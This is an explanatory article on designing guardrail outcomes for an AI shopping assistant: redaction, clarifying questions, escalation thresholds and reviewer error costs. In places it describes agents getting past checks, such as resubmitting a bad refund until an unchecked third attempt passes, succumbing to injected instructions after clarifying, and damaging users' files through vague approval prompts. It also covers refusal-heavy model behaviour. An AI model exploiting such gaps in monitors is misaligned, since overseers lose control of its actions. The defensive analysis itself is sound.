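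MAS-Guard's "confirmation" pauses an action until the user approves it, whereas the retailer's "clarify" asks the user for a missing fact. Asking for approval is useful when an agent might do something its user does not want. It would not stop refund fraud, because a dishonest customer would approve the refund, so the retailer needs a reviewer who has no stake in the decision.

Each checker in MAS-Guard reports only whether it found a violation, with a rationale, and the system's owner sets which of the four outcomes follows from which violation. A company can therefore use simple checkers and still have more than two outcomes.

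### What a monitor can enforce

Research on computer security explains why some outcomes need more complex mechanisms than others. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. The monitors it considers check each of the program's actions in turn and halt the program before an action that would break the policy.

Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone by anything that follows. "Never refund one customer more than $500 in a day" is a safety property because the payment that takes the total over $500 violates it. A monitor that keeps a running total can stop that payment.

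"Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" is not a safety property. The email may still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited, so a violation is never certain.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors called *edit automata*, which change the stream of actions as it passes. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes their two extra powers, inserting actions and suppressing actions without ending the program. An edit automaton can enforce the email rule by holding back the payment until the email appears and then releasing both.

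In these terms, most of the retailer's outcomes need the more powerful kind of monitor:

| Outcome | What the monitor does to the stream of actions | Is a monitor that can only halt enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Nothing | Yes |
| Block, ending the whole session | Halts it | Yes |
| Block, stopping one item | Suppresses the item | No |
| Redact | Suppresses the original and inserts a cleaned version | No |
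| Clarify | Suppresses the item, inserts a question, and may insert the item later | No |
| Escalate | Suppresses the item, inserts a request to a reviewer, and may insert the item later | No |

At the retailer, the conversation continues after the assistant refuses a refund, so even an ordinary block requires suppression. It also requires an insertion, which is the refusal message.

Giving a gate more operations does not always let it enforce more policies. *What Can Be Enforced?* analyses a gate that must allow, block or replace each action before it happens. The gate must prevent every violation without ever altering a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. The paper proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and that the ability to replace actions does not let it enforce any more policies. The email rule shows why, because the gate cannot take back a payment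 once it has gone out, but blocking the payment may interfere with a refund whose email was about to follow.

Replacement can still reduce the number of good items the gate stops, so redaction is worth having even though it does not let the retailer enforce the email rule.

A retailer that can hold items for later release could enforce the email rule by holding each refund until the assistant has written the email. This works only if the assistant writes the email without waiting for the refund to go through, since otherwise the refund and the email would each wait for the other. *What Can Be Enforced?* has no separate theorem for escalation to a person. Its result on which policies are enforceable also assumes that every check gives the right answer, so it describes the best that a set of outcomes could achieve, and a retailer with fallible checkers will do worse.

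### Few outcomes or many

Fatmi argues for a small set. Faramesh has three outcomes, none of them intermediate or probabilistic, and an action may run only if the outcome is "permit". The software that carries out actions therefore has a single condition to test. Human approval does not need a fourth outcome. When a reviewer approves a deferred action, the approval becomes part of the system's recorded state, and Faramesh evaluates the action again under the same rules. One drawback is that Faramesh also returns "deny" when it cannot complete an evaluation.

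Every extra outcome also has to work wherever it can occur. Pydantic's harness has five outcomes and checks four things: the prompt, the arguments of a tool call, the tool's result and the final output. Four of the 20 combinations are invalid, which leaves 16 behaviours for developers to understand and test. There are further exceptions. For example, the harness raises an error if a check tries to replace text in a prompt that has attachments, because writing back a single cleaned text would drop the attached files. The kettle customer's message, which contains a card number and has a damage report attached, would trigger this error.

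Some systems can carry out an outcome only in some of the places they run. According to Cisco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a page on its DefenseClaw guardrail, the software can pause an agent and ask an operator on some connectors, but it downgrades a "confirm" verdict on others. A log that recorded only the verdict would include "confirm" verdicts that no operator was asked about.

A larger set of outcomes is useful because allowing and blocking are sometimes both bad options. Suppose 2% of the retailer's messages are harmless but contain a card number. Blocking all 20,000 of them would cost $4,000 a day at $0.20 each, and allowing them would send card numbers to the model. Redaction avoids both problems by removing the card number and letting the rest of the message through.

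Suppose a refund has a 10% chance of being wrong. Paying it costs $10 on average, because a wrong refund costs $100. Blocking it costs $4.50 on average, because blocking a good refund costs $5 and there is a 90% chance that this one is good. Escalating it to a human costs $2 if the reviewer always decides correctly. Without the escalate outcome, the retailer's best option is to block the refund, which costs more than twice as much as a review.

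There is little direct evidence on how much the extra outcomes help. Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with agents built on three models. It reduced the overall rate of successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, and performance on harmless tasks met the standard the team had set. But these figures compare MAS-Guard with unguarded agents, so they do not show how much confirmation and reflection contributed beyond allow and block.

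The retailer can have both advantages if the deciding component chooses among all the outcomes and the payment software pays only when the outcome is "allow".

That rule also protects the retailer when the list grows. Unkey's firewall for web requests has only one action, "deny", but its developers defined the actions as a list so that they could later add others, such as "log" or "challenge". An Oracle programming kit for its API gateway has "allow", "block" and a third value for anything that version of the kit does not recognise. The third value lets an older program read a newer answer without crashing, but the program still has to do something with the item. If the retailer's payment software paid every refund not marked "block" and "escalate" was added later, older copies would pay the refunds that were meant for review.

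### A test for adding an outcome

A new outcome should be added only if it changes whether an item proceeds, what form it takes, or who can release it. The enforcement software must also be able to carry out the outcome at every check that might return it. Clarify and escalate both hold an item, but they count as two outcomes because the customer's answer releases an item held for clarification, while a reviewer releases an escalated one. Information that does not affect the item belongs in a separate field.

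**Flag** fails this test. AgentOS's *Enumeration GuardrailAction*, a reference page for an agent framework, lists allow, flag, sanitize and block. Flagged content passes through, just as it does under allow, and the system records the evaluation for review. If the retailer flagged 30,000 messages a day and an analyst counted only "allow" as delivered, the daily total would be 30,000 too low. A message might also need both redaction and a later review, but a system with one outcome per item would have to drop one of them.

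A "flag" outcome does lead to action, since staff read the flagged messages, but only after the customer has received them. A separate "needs review" field would bring the same messages to the staff's attention, and it would also work for redacted and blocked ones.

Companies also use flags to try out a new rule before enforcing it, but a log-only setting does this better because it records which outcome the rule chose. DefenseClaw has an "observe" mode that never blocks, and Faramesh has a "shadow" mode that evaluates and records decisions without enforcing them. If the retailer tried a new refund rule this way, the log could record that the rule chose "block" and that the payment went through anyway. A "flag" entry would not show whether the rule would have blocked the refund or escalated it.

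MAS-Guard's "reflection" fails for the same reason as "flag". The action goes ahead, and the agent receives feedback that may help it correct course. The retailer could record this as an allow with a note to the model.

In Pydantic's harness, **retry** sends the model's output back with an instruction such as "Include at least one source citation." This effectively blocks the first draft, because the user never receives it. The user may still get a good answer from the new draft, which is a separate item with its own check. Rerunning a checker that crashed is a different operation, because it responds to a failure of the check itself.

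Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives an example with no retry outcome. A coding agent proposes insecure database code, the guardrail rejects it, and the agent revises it. The guardrail checks each new version until one passes. The retailer could likewise record each rejected draft as a block and let the chat software ask for up to two more. If neither passes, the customer gets a refusal.

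Recording retries as blocks also lets engineers count them. Pydantic's tracing creates a guardrail entry for each block and replacement but not for a retry, which appears as an ordinary request to the model. An engineer who looked only at the guardrail entries would not notice if the model needed three attempts for half its replies.

Retrying is riskier once a tool has run. Pydantic warns that if a check on a tool's result triggers a retry, the tool runs again even though its first run has already taken effect. If the tool is the retailer's payment software, the customer could receive the $40 twice.

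## Redact and clarify

Suppose a customer writes: "Order 58213, the kettle came cracked. Please refund the $40 to my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111." (Payment companies publish that number for testing.) The refund request is legitimate, but the card number should not reach the model. Redacting it takes four steps.

1. **Locate the span.** The card detector in Pydantic's harness looks for 13 to 19 digits, in any grouping, that start with 2 to 6 and pass the Luhn check, a checksum built into card numbers. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total must be divisible by 10. Here it is 30, so the detector reports a card number and its position. The order number has only five digits and doesn't match.
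2. **Replace it.** The software puts "[redacted:credit_card]" in place of the digits. Because the placeholder names what it replaced, the model can see that the customer gave a card number and need not ask for one. It doesn't need the digits either, since the payment software already has the card that paid for the order.
3. **Recheck the new text.** Replacement can go wrong even if detection was right. If the detector counts positions in bytes and the replacement code counts characters, a row of emoji earlier in the message can shift the placeholder past the card number and leave all 16 digits in place. A second run of the detector would find them, and the system should then stop the message.
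4. **Record the removal without the value.** The log needs the type of data, its position and length, and the version of the detector. Pydantic's tracing never records the removed value. A hash of the card number is not a safe substitute. Anyone who knows the six digits that identify the bank has only a billion valid numbers left to try, which is quick work for a computer.

The order of the checks matters too. In Pydantic's harness, every check that runs after a redactor examines the cleaned text. The retailer might want this if another company hosts its injection detector. But if a later check blocks the message, the harness never writes the cleaned version to the conversation history, so the original stays there. Running the redactor last avoids this, but then the earlier checks receive the card number.

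### Three ways redaction fails

The detector can miss a span. In the earlier example, 20,000 messages a day contained a card number, so a detector that found 97% of them would still let 600 through to the model. Pattern matching finds data by its shape, so it misses a number that the customer writes out in words or sends in a photo. Some secrets also have little recognizable shape, such as one type of Amazon access key that is 40 characters with no prefix. Pydantic leaves it out of its default patterns because a pattern for it would also match ordinary encoded data. Customers can also split a number across two messages. Pydantic's adapter for tool results joins adjacent pieces of text before scanning them, and the retailer would need to do something similar for consecutive messages.

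Redaction can also change what a message means. Pydantic warns that its email pattern matches "git@github.com" in a command for downloading code, so the model receives a command that no longer works. At the retailer, the Luhn check could cause a similar problem because about one in ten random digit strings passes it. If order numbers had 13 digits and began with 2, the detector would remove roughly a tenth of them, and the assistant would ask customers for a number they had just given. A customer who complains that a refund went to the wrong card may mention two cards, and both would become the same placeholder unless the placeholders were numbered. Placeholders don't help when a customer sends a new delivery address, because the address is the content of the request. The retailer has to let the model see it or collect it through a separate form.

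The third failure is that redaction can come too late. Pydantic's harness, like NVIDIA's toolkit, cannot redact what it has already streamed to the user. The retailer could hold back any run of digits until it ends and then test it, which would delay the reply only slightly. That works for card numbers but not for a harm classifier that has to read the whole reply. Pydantic also lets a slow input check run alongside the model to save time, but this mode cannot redact incoming messages because the model has already started on the original text.

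### Redacted for the user, stored in the cache

Even accurate redaction of a complete reply can come too late. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) is a design record for nr-llm, an extension that connects the TYPO3 content management system to language models. The first design, dated 18 July 2026, placed the guardrail outside all the other software layers that handle a reply. Replies travel outwards from the model provider, so they passed through every other layer before reaching the guardrail.

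One of the inner layers was an idempotency cache, which keeps each reply for 24 hours so that a repeated request gets the same answer without another call to the model. If a model repeated a password in its reply, the cache saved the password, possibly on shared storage, before the guardrail removed it from the copy sent to the user.

Netresearch corrected the order a day later by moving the guardrail inside the idempotency cache and a second response cache. The caches now receive only redacted text, and a blocked reply never reaches them. The change also prevents a cache from returning the old reply when the guardrail requests a retry. Streamed replies still bypass the guardrail.

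Reading the replies would not have revealed the leak in the first design. The retailer can test for this kind of leak by sending a made-up card number through the assistant and then searching every cache, log and database for that number.

### Partial answers

A model can also leave out the prohibited part as it writes, so nothing needs redacting afterwards. OpenAI trains its models to do this with a method called safe-completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with training a model only to comply or refuse. OpenAI's older o3 model received two questions asking for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded one in full but refused the other because its wording sounded more suspicious. When GPT-5, trained with safe-completion, received the neutral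 question, it withheld the details and offered help with safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a safe partial answer has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy permits.

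OpenAI tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training, and on o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. For each of 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five outside reviewers compared the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
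| Controlled test, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The company was evaluating its own method. Its automated helpfulness scale also gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition, so some improvement on that scale was certain. The human comparisons do not have this scoring problem.

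In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how users react to partial answers. They asked 480 people to imagine making requests with innocent or malicious motives and showed them prewritten replies. The participants rated 3,840 replies in all. Every kind of refusal scored worse than full compliance, but partial answers reduced positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. The imagined motives made almost no difference.

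These ratings measure satisfaction, and people playing malicious users also preferred full compliance, so a high rating does not mean that a reply was safe. The partial answers Zheng and colleagues tested were also deliberately vague and included no notice that anything was missing. A retailer should not copy this, because a customer who doesn't know the answer is incomplete has no reason to call the helpline. OpenAI's example openly declines the dangerous part, and the retailer can do the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a related approach, keeping the refusal but steering its wording towards an explanation and safe alternatives.

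### When a question helps

A partial answer doesn't help a customer who wants a refund, because half a refund would neither satisfy an honest customer nor comply with the retailer's policy. Clarifying, which means prompting the user for missing information, makes sense when one missing fact would change the decision and the user can supply it truthfully.

Missing facts often determine whether a request is acceptable. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) studies 150 cybersecurity requests selected by three experts. Fifty are ambiguous, either because the requested capability has both good and bad uses or because the request leaves out who authorised the work, what the target is or where the code will run. For example, scanning a server for weaknesses is routine with the owner's permission but may be a crime without it.

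But asking "Do you have permission?" does not show that the user has it, because an intruder can also answer yes. Questions about purpose have the same weakness. If a customer asks the retailer's assistant how to open a home safe without the code, both owners and burglars will have a reasonable answer to "Why do you need to know?" Asking for an order number is better because software can check whether the order belongs to the customer's account and includes that safe.

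The retailer's costs depend on which question it asks. Suppose it has 100 refund requests where the only doubt is whether the customer owns the order, and 10 of them are dishonest. Asking a question costs $0.20 in lost patience. All 100 customers can give a plausible reason for wanting a refund, but only 80 of the 90 honest customers and one of the 10 dishonest ones can give an order number that matches the account.

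| What the retailer does with the 100 requests | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pays them all | $1,000 |
| Blocks them all | $450 |
| Sends them all to a reviewer who is always right | $200 |
| Asks for a reason, then pays | $1,020 |
| Asks for the order number, pays the 81 that match and has the other 19 reviewed | $158 |

Asking for a reason is worse than not asking, since it costs $20 and changes no decision. Asking for the order number lowers the share of wrong refunds among those paid from 10% to just over 1%. But if two dishonest customers could give a matching number instead of one, the cost would rise to $256 and reviewing everything would be cheaper. An order number also doesn't help against a customer who bought a kettle and is lying about it being cracked.

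### Limiting the number of questions

Without a limit on questions, somebody could keep trying order numbers until one matched, while honest customers gave up. The retailer needs only two questions. It first asks for the order number. If that does not match, it asks for something else, such as the purchase date and delivery postcode, since the customer may have lost the receipt. XACML's ban on requesting the same item twice serves a similar purpose.

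The retailer also has to decide in advance what happens after the second question, or after 24 hours without an answer. For refunds, a reviewer should take over, because reviewing the 19 unresolved requests above costs $38, while blocking them would wrongly stop 10 good ones at a cost of $50. For ordinary messages, a review costs more than a wrong block, so the retailer should block.

Each answer to a clarifying question is a new message and needs its own input check. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPI* that AI agents are much more vulnerable to injected instructions after asking for clarification than when carrying out a complete request.

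### What the measurements show about asking

Telling a model to ask more questions does not make it better at recognising unsafe requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Under the kind that instructed the model to ask a clarifying question when the user's intent was unclear, 47.4% of replies asked for clarification, compared with 32.3% under the others.

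To measure how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones, they used a statistic from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of unsafe requests refused) − *z*(share of safe requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. A higher *d′* means better separation, and a model gains little by refusing more of everything. The average *d′* was 2.28 with the clarifying prompts and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly. For a model that makes both kinds of error equally often, these averages correspond to error rates of about 13% and 11%.

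This small drop may not be a real loss. The calculation counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that responds to a dangerous request with a sensible question scores as if it had missed the danger. The labels are also rough, because an automated judge assigned them and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with only 72. More importantly, Gupta and Tanwisuth measured whether models ask clarifying questions, not whether the answers lead to better decisions.

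*Useless but Safe?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model that first refuses a harmless request becomes helpful as the conversation continues. The simulated user can give a legitimate purpose, reword the request or complain that the model is being too cautious. Becoming helpful is the right result if the user is honest, but a dishonest user can do all of these things too, and rewording or complaining adds no new facts. A model could therefore do well on such a test by giving in to persistence. At the retailer, an answer should release a refund only if it supplies the fact that the guardrail asked for.

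### Feedback to an agent

A guardrail can also send its objection to the agent that proposed an action. MAS-Guard's "reflection" does this while letting the action go ahead, and Kachuee and colleagues intend it for behaviour that the agent can still correct. It is poorly suited to refunds, because the money has gone by the time the agent reads the feedback.

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), gives an agent feedback before it acts. When the agent proposes to change a record, program code first checks facts in the tool results, such as dates and amounts. A separate model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed the change. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the proposal fails, JevAct discards it and tells the agent what was wrong. The agent can then correct the action, ask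 the user for the missing information or explain why it cannot help.

Another language model writes these questions in advance from the company's policy. Its instructions are to prefer facts in tool results to the user's claims, for the same reason that the retailer asks for an order number, and not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody has discussed it. Without the second instruction, one check on a phone-support task treated "the user is not travelling" as settled when no one had asked, whereas with it the checklist included a step to ask the user.

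The tests compared each agent with and without JevAct, running every task three times. On 114 phone-support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On 50 airline tasks, four of six agents improved on that measure and two got worse.

An agent might improve just because it gets a second attempt, so *Think Before You Act* also tested the feedback against a placebo. In a single run of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 50% on its own and 72% with JevAct. With the placebo, which flagged every change once without checking it, GPT-4.1 still completed 50%. With the code checks alone it completed 68%, so most of the gain came from facts that a program can verify. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, however, random flags helped as much as real ones. The phone-support gain also disappeared when a different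 model played the customer.

JevAct's limit on revisions would be unsafe for the retailer. It allows two revisions for a change to a record and then carries out the next proposal without checking it, so that a mistaken check cannot hold up the agent forever. An agent that kept proposing the same bad refund would get it through on the third attempt. The retailer should also check the last proposal and block the refund if it still fails.

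Even then, some bad refunds would pass. In a sample of 260 proposed changes, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those broke none of the compiled rules, because the rules covered company policy, not the user's request. For example, an agent could follow every rule and still refund the toaster instead of the kettle.

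## Abstain and escalate

A courier writes a damage report in Icelandic. The retailer's injection detector, which its developers tested only on English, processes the whole report and returns "cannot judge". This is an *abstention*, which is easy to confuse with two other events.

| Event | Example | Status and finding | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker crashes | The detector times out on the damage report | Failed, no usable finding | Retries, or uses the fallback |
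| A checker abstains | The detector reads the Icelandic report and returns "cannot judge" | Completed, "cannot judge" | Converts the abstention into a final outcome |
| The assistant doesn't know | A customer asks when the bank will credit the $40, and the assistant replies "I don't know" | Completed, no violation | Allows the reply |

An engineer who mistakes the abstention for a crash will rerun the detector, probably get the same result, and then look for an outage that didn't happen. The assistant's "I don't know" is an ordinary reply, so the output check allows it unless it contains prohibited content, such as another customer's address.

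An abstention is one checker's vote, and the payment software cannot act on it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that keeps the vote separate from the outcome. It records an AI agent's tool calls and tracks which data went into which file. Suppose a user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into the report. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history shows the violation. The monitor returns "violation", "allowed" or, if the history is incomplete, "unknown". A separate gate blocks the action if the result is "violation" or "unknown".

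Under that conversion rule, one agent completed 83.3% of its legitimate tasks when the records were complete, but only 76.7% when the researchers withheld part of them. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing.

Many checkers cannot abstain. Azizi and colleagues tested five small models built to choose among fixed answers, and only one could return "insufficient evidence". The other four must return allow or block, even for a report in a language they cannot read.

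### Why some abstentions will remain

Testing the detector on Icelandic would remove this abstention. But Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for some policies, no checker can answer every time and always be right.

Their result depends on whether the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine in finite time whether the policy forbids it. "No reply may contain a phrase on this list" is decidable, but "No reply may contain a program that deletes a file when run" is not. For any program A, one can write a second program that simulates A and then deletes a file if A stops. A perfect checker for the second program would therefore reveal whether A ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for all programs.

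The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite text. Under that assumption, a guard that blocks all forbidden texts and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, anyone can classify a text by trying prompts and random seeds in order until the model produces it, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, so this procedure is an algorithm that decides the policy.

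If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. A guard that catches everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Adding an abstain option does not avoid the problem, because a checker that is right whenever it answers must abstain on infinitely many texts. If it abstained on only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those texts would make it a perfect checker, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

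The theorem has little bearing on the retailer's daily queue. It sets no minimum for the average error rate, and the infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that nobody ever writes. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them and a perfect guard exists in principle, though no general method constructs one from the length limit. A monitor that can observe and stop every action can enforce a list of prohibited actions exactly, so the retailer can cap refunds without error. Most of the guard's abstentions will come from missing facts and unfamiliar inputs.

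The theorem shows that no contract can guarantee a perfect filter for anything defined by its meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy instead set an acceptable error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker, and name the people who will review the filter's mistakes.

### When a review is worth its cost

Sending every doubtful item to a person would be expensive, so the retailer needs to know how much doubt justifies a review. The standard method is Chow's rule, published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If every mistake costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the classifier should decline when the probability of the positive class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

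The retailer's two kinds of mistake have different costs. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs, which gives two separate thresholds. They are simple to derive. Let *p* be the probability that an item violates the policy, *H* the cost of letting a violation through, *B* the cost of blocking a good item, and *E* the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are:

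- allow: *pH*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- escalate: *E*

Escalating is cheaper than allowing when *E* < *pH*, which means *p* > *E*/*H*. It is cheaper than blocking when *E* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* < 1 − *E*/*B*. The retailer should therefore escalate when

*E*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *E*/*B*

This band exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which means *E* < *HB*/(*H* + *B*). The right-hand side is the expected cost per item when *p* = *B*/(*H* + *B*), where allowing and blocking are equally expensive. Without reviewers, the retailer's expected cost per item is highest at this level of risk, so a review that costs more than that amount is never worthwhile.

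| | Refunds | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a violation let through, *H* | $100 | $50 |
| Cost of a good item blocked, *B* | $5 | $0.20 |
| Cost of a review, *E* | $2 | $2 |
| Lower threshold, *E*/*H* | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Upper threshold, 1 − *E*/*B* | 0.60 | −9 |
| Most a review may cost, *HB*/(*H* + *B*) | $4.76 | $0.199 |
| Result | Pay below 2%, escalate from 2% to 60%, block above 60% | No band: allow below 0.4%, block above |

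The upper threshold for messages is negative because a review costs more than a wrong block.

A cheaper reviewer, such as a larger language model that cost $0.01 per message and was always right, would be worth consulting whenever *p* was between 0.02% and 95%. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of middle band for the commands that coding agents send to an operating system. Fixed rules give each command a risk score, and two thresholds sort the commands into allow, warn and deny. Only "warn" cases can go to a language model, and *CARE* denies some of these without consulting one because the evidence against them is already strong. If no model is available, it blocks every "warn" case.

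In the paper's main test, adding a language model for a second opinion raised CARE's F1 only from 84.99% to 85.64%, and increased the average time per command from 0.34 to 2.32 milliseconds.

### Where the probability comes from

Chow's rule needs a true probability, but a checker's score often isn't one. CARE's score, for example, is a weighted sum of warning signs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

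The retailer only needs to know whether a refund's chance of being wrong is below 2%, above 60% or in between, so a refund with an 80% chance gets the same outcome as one with a 95% chance. It could have staff check a sample of past refunds near each threshold and count how many were wrong. Alternatively, it could avoid estimating probabilities by trying many pairs of score thresholds on past refunds with known results and keeping the pair that would have cost the least.

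The band can also be used to convert abstentions into decisions, based on the share of them that turn out to be violations. In a test of 120 forbidden and 120 permitted actions, Hossain and colleagues' monitor returned "unknown" for six of the forbidden actions and two of the permitted ones. Three quarters of the unknown cases were violations, so blocking them would be cheapest at the retailer's refund costs.

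But half the actions in that test were forbidden. If 1% of the retailer's refunds were wrong and its detector abstained at the same rates, about 3% of the abstentions would be wrong refunds, and the retailer should escalate the abstentions. Eight cases are too few to base a policy on, but the calculation shows why the retailer has to measure the share of wrong refunds among abstentions on its own traffic.

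Escalating only low-confidence classifications misses many mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, so that users could set rules for each category. With a simulated rule of "never", the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Sending low-confidence classifications to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools scored low enough to trigger a question.

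That system was not under attack. Azizi and colleagues found that decisions an attacker has manipulated can look just as confident as other decisions, so escalation based on confidence can miss them. The retailer should also send reviewers a random sample of refunds and every refund above a set amount, whatever the confidence score.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The band from 2% to 60% assumes perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that they approve a share *a* of the bad items and refuse a share *r* of the good ones. An escalation then costs

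*E* + *p* × *a* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *B*

and the same comparison with allowing and blocking gives new thresholds:

- lower: (*E* + *rB*) ÷ ((1 − *a*)*H* + *rB*)
- upper: ((1 − *r*)*B* − *E*) ÷ ((1 − *r*)*B* + *aH*)

Hossain and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first described the action briefly, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, plus a sentence stating their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

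The last column below applies their error rates to the retailer's refund costs.

| What reviewers see | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused | When to escalate a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Perfect reviewers) | 0% | 0% | *p* from 2% to 60% |
| Facts plus combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | *p* from 3.5% to 8.1% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | *p* from 3.9% to 6.4% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | *p* from 4.4% to 5.2% |
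| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | Never |

With the simplest screen, the reviewers approve more than half of the bad actions, and at $2 each their reviews are not worth paying for at any level of risk. Even with the best screen, escalation is worthwhile only within a very narrow range of risk. For the earlier refund with a 10% chance of being wrong, escalating to these reviewers costs about $5.05, more than the $4.50 cost of blocking it.

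Professional refund staff may do much better than unpaid volunteers looking at unfamiliar cases. They could also do worse, because bad requests made up half of the test and will be much rarer at the retailer. It is also uncertain whether the fourth screen is better than the third. After adjustment, it led to 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the simplest screen to 33 with the best, so the $2 might have to rise too.

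### What a complete escalation contains

An escalation needs an owner, the context for the decision, a deadline and a default outcome if the deadline passes. For the Icelandic kettle report, the owner could be the reviewer on duty at the refunds desk, with the shift supervisor as deputy. The reviewer would see the order, the $40, the refund policy, the report with a translation, and the reason for the escalation. The deadline could be 24 hours, after which the retailer blocks the refund and tells the customer how to ask again.

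It is easy to escalate a decision without giving the reviewer enough context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that did not explain what the action would do. One user approved a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. "Approve refund?" would be just as uninformative if the reviewer could not see that the same account had received three refunds that week.

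Errico's AARM specification has separate rules for defer and for step-up, its version of escalate. For a step-up, the system must hold the action, route the request to a designated approver, show that person the full context and enforce a time limit. Errico recommends denying the action if time runs out.

A system must defer in three situations:

- A rule needs information that the session does not yet contain.
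- Two rules of equal priority disagree.
- The system's confidence score, if it has one, falls below a set threshold.

A system can defer a decision without involving a person. If it needs a purchase date to decide on a refund but the order database is down, it can wait for the database to recover and then decide by itself. Any action that depends on the decision has to wait too, so the assistant could not send an email confirming the refund, but it should still answer a question about opening hours.

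When a deferral times out, the specification requires the system to deny the action by default and forbids letting it through. The system must also limit how many actions one session can have pending, and deny new ones beyond that limit. This stops a single conversation from piling up undecided refunds. A thousand conversations with one doubtful refund each could still overwhelm the reviewers, so the retailer also needs a plan for the total queue.

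Denying a request when its review deadline expires can cost more than approving it. For a refund with a 3% chance of being wrong, paying costs $3 on average and blocking costs $4.85. But if the retailer paid every refund that reached its deadline, an attacker could overload the reviewers with doubtful requests and wait to be paid. Blocking expired requests removes that incentive, and honest customers can still ask again.

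An approval can also become outdated while it waits. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is approved and queued. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence. If the queue treats the order as approved, the trade goes ahead under the old limit. Shajari attaches a version number to each authorisation, and the last checkpoint rejects an order whose number is out of date. At the retailer, a customer might get the $40 back in a shop while the online request is waiting for review, so the payment software should check again just before it pays.

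### How much work reviewers can do

If the retailer escalates 10% of its 20,000 daily refunds and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours a day. That requires about 11 people reviewing for six hours each and, at $2 per review, costs $4,000 a day. Escalating 10% of the million messages would take more than 3,300 hours a day.

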